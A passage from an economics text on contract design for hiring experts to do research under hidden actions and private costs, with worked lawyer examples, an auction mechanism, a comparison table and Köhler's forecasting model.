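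Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, extend the auction to experts who may have any set of tests at any costs. Experts bid for a contract that pays the winner whatever the findings are worth to the client. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each expert does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do, and the client's net gain equals what the second-best expert would have been worth as a fully observed employee.

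For the client in the first example, a low-cost lawyer would be worth 0.2 as such an employee and a high-cost one 0.125. The auction brings the client 0.144 on average with two bidders and 0.1625 with three, compared with the 0.139 it earns from one lawyer when it cannot check results. Unlike Yoder's menu, the auction doesn't require the client to know how common each type is. But the winner has to accept possible fines and cannot resign, and the client learns only what one expert finds.

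### The two losses side by side

The table compares hidden choice when the client knows the lawyer's cost with private cost when the client can see the experiment.

| | Hidden choice | Private cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the client does not know | Which experiment the lawyer ran | How costly research is for the lawyer |
| Who earns rent | Any lawyer, if a pay floor or the right to leave limits punishment | Every type hired, except the one with the highest cost |
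| Which research suffers | Rare, conclusive findings if results are verifiable; small searches have the largest markups if they are not and pay has a floor | Research by every type except the one with the lowest cost |
| What removes the loss | A risk-neutral lawyer who can pay fines; either property is enough if results are verifiable | Knowing the lawyer's cost, or signing before the lawyer knows it, if the lawyer is risk-neutral and cannot leave |

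If the results are already verifiable, a client would therefore waste money by monitoring a risk-neutral lawyer who can pay fines. The client would do better to find out what such work usually costs or to invite a second bid.

### Private costs with a floor under pay

Yoder's researcher is risk-neutral and has no limited liability. When costs are private and pay cannot fall below a floor, hiding the choice of experiment can add to the loss, even if the lawyer is risk-neutral and results are verifiable.

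Suppose the client earns 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one, the prior is 0.28, and one lawyer in ten has the multiplier of 1.25 while the rest have 2. Under the best menu, the low-cost lawyer runs a search that ends at 0.1 or 0.9, and the high-cost lawyer runs one that ends at 0.26 or 0.74. If the client could see the experiment, it would pay fixed fees of 0.146 and 0.018, so the floor would not matter. If it paid for results instead, it could get the same outcome at the same cost only by fining the lawyer 0.012 for a file at 0.1.

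Without fines, the low-cost lawyer can exploit the fee of 0.423 that the client pays for a file at 0.74 to reimburse the high-cost lawyer. The low-cost lawyer can aim for 0.74 but, when the evidence points the other way, continue to 0.16 instead of stopping at 0.26. This forfeits a fee of less than 0.001 and raises the chance of ending at 0.74 from 4% to 21%. If the client orders the same two searches and leaves the high-cost lawyer no rent, the low-cost lawyer's rent rises from 0.007 to 0.019. Asking lawyers to declare their costs does not help, because the low-cost lawyer can claim to have high costs and search in the same way.

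Köhler models forecasting by an expert whose costs are private, whose precision is hidden and whose pay cannot fall below zero. When the client knows the expert's cost, the best contract usually does not reward a recommendation that proves right. Suppose temperatures average 20 degrees and the expert's own evidence points to 24. If that evidence is as precise as the past record, the best forecast is 22, but Köhler's contract pays only if the temperature is very close to 24. More precise evidence is more likely to be close to the truth, so this reward gives the expert the strongest incentive to increase precision. If each unit of precision costs the same amount, the expert receives on average twice the cost of the research.

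Under that contract, a client who does not know the expert's cost also does not know how precise the evidence is. If the expert reports 24, the client cannot tell how far to move from 20. Paying for an accurate recommendation gives the expert a weaker reason to do research but makes the report more useful. Köhler finds that paying for accuracy is better when the client is very uncertain about the expert's cost, and suggests that this is why real experts often earn rewards for being right.

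Köhler deliberately leaves out risk aversion, as Carroll does in the model of robust contracts. None of the models discussed here combines private research costs with both risk aversion and limited liability.
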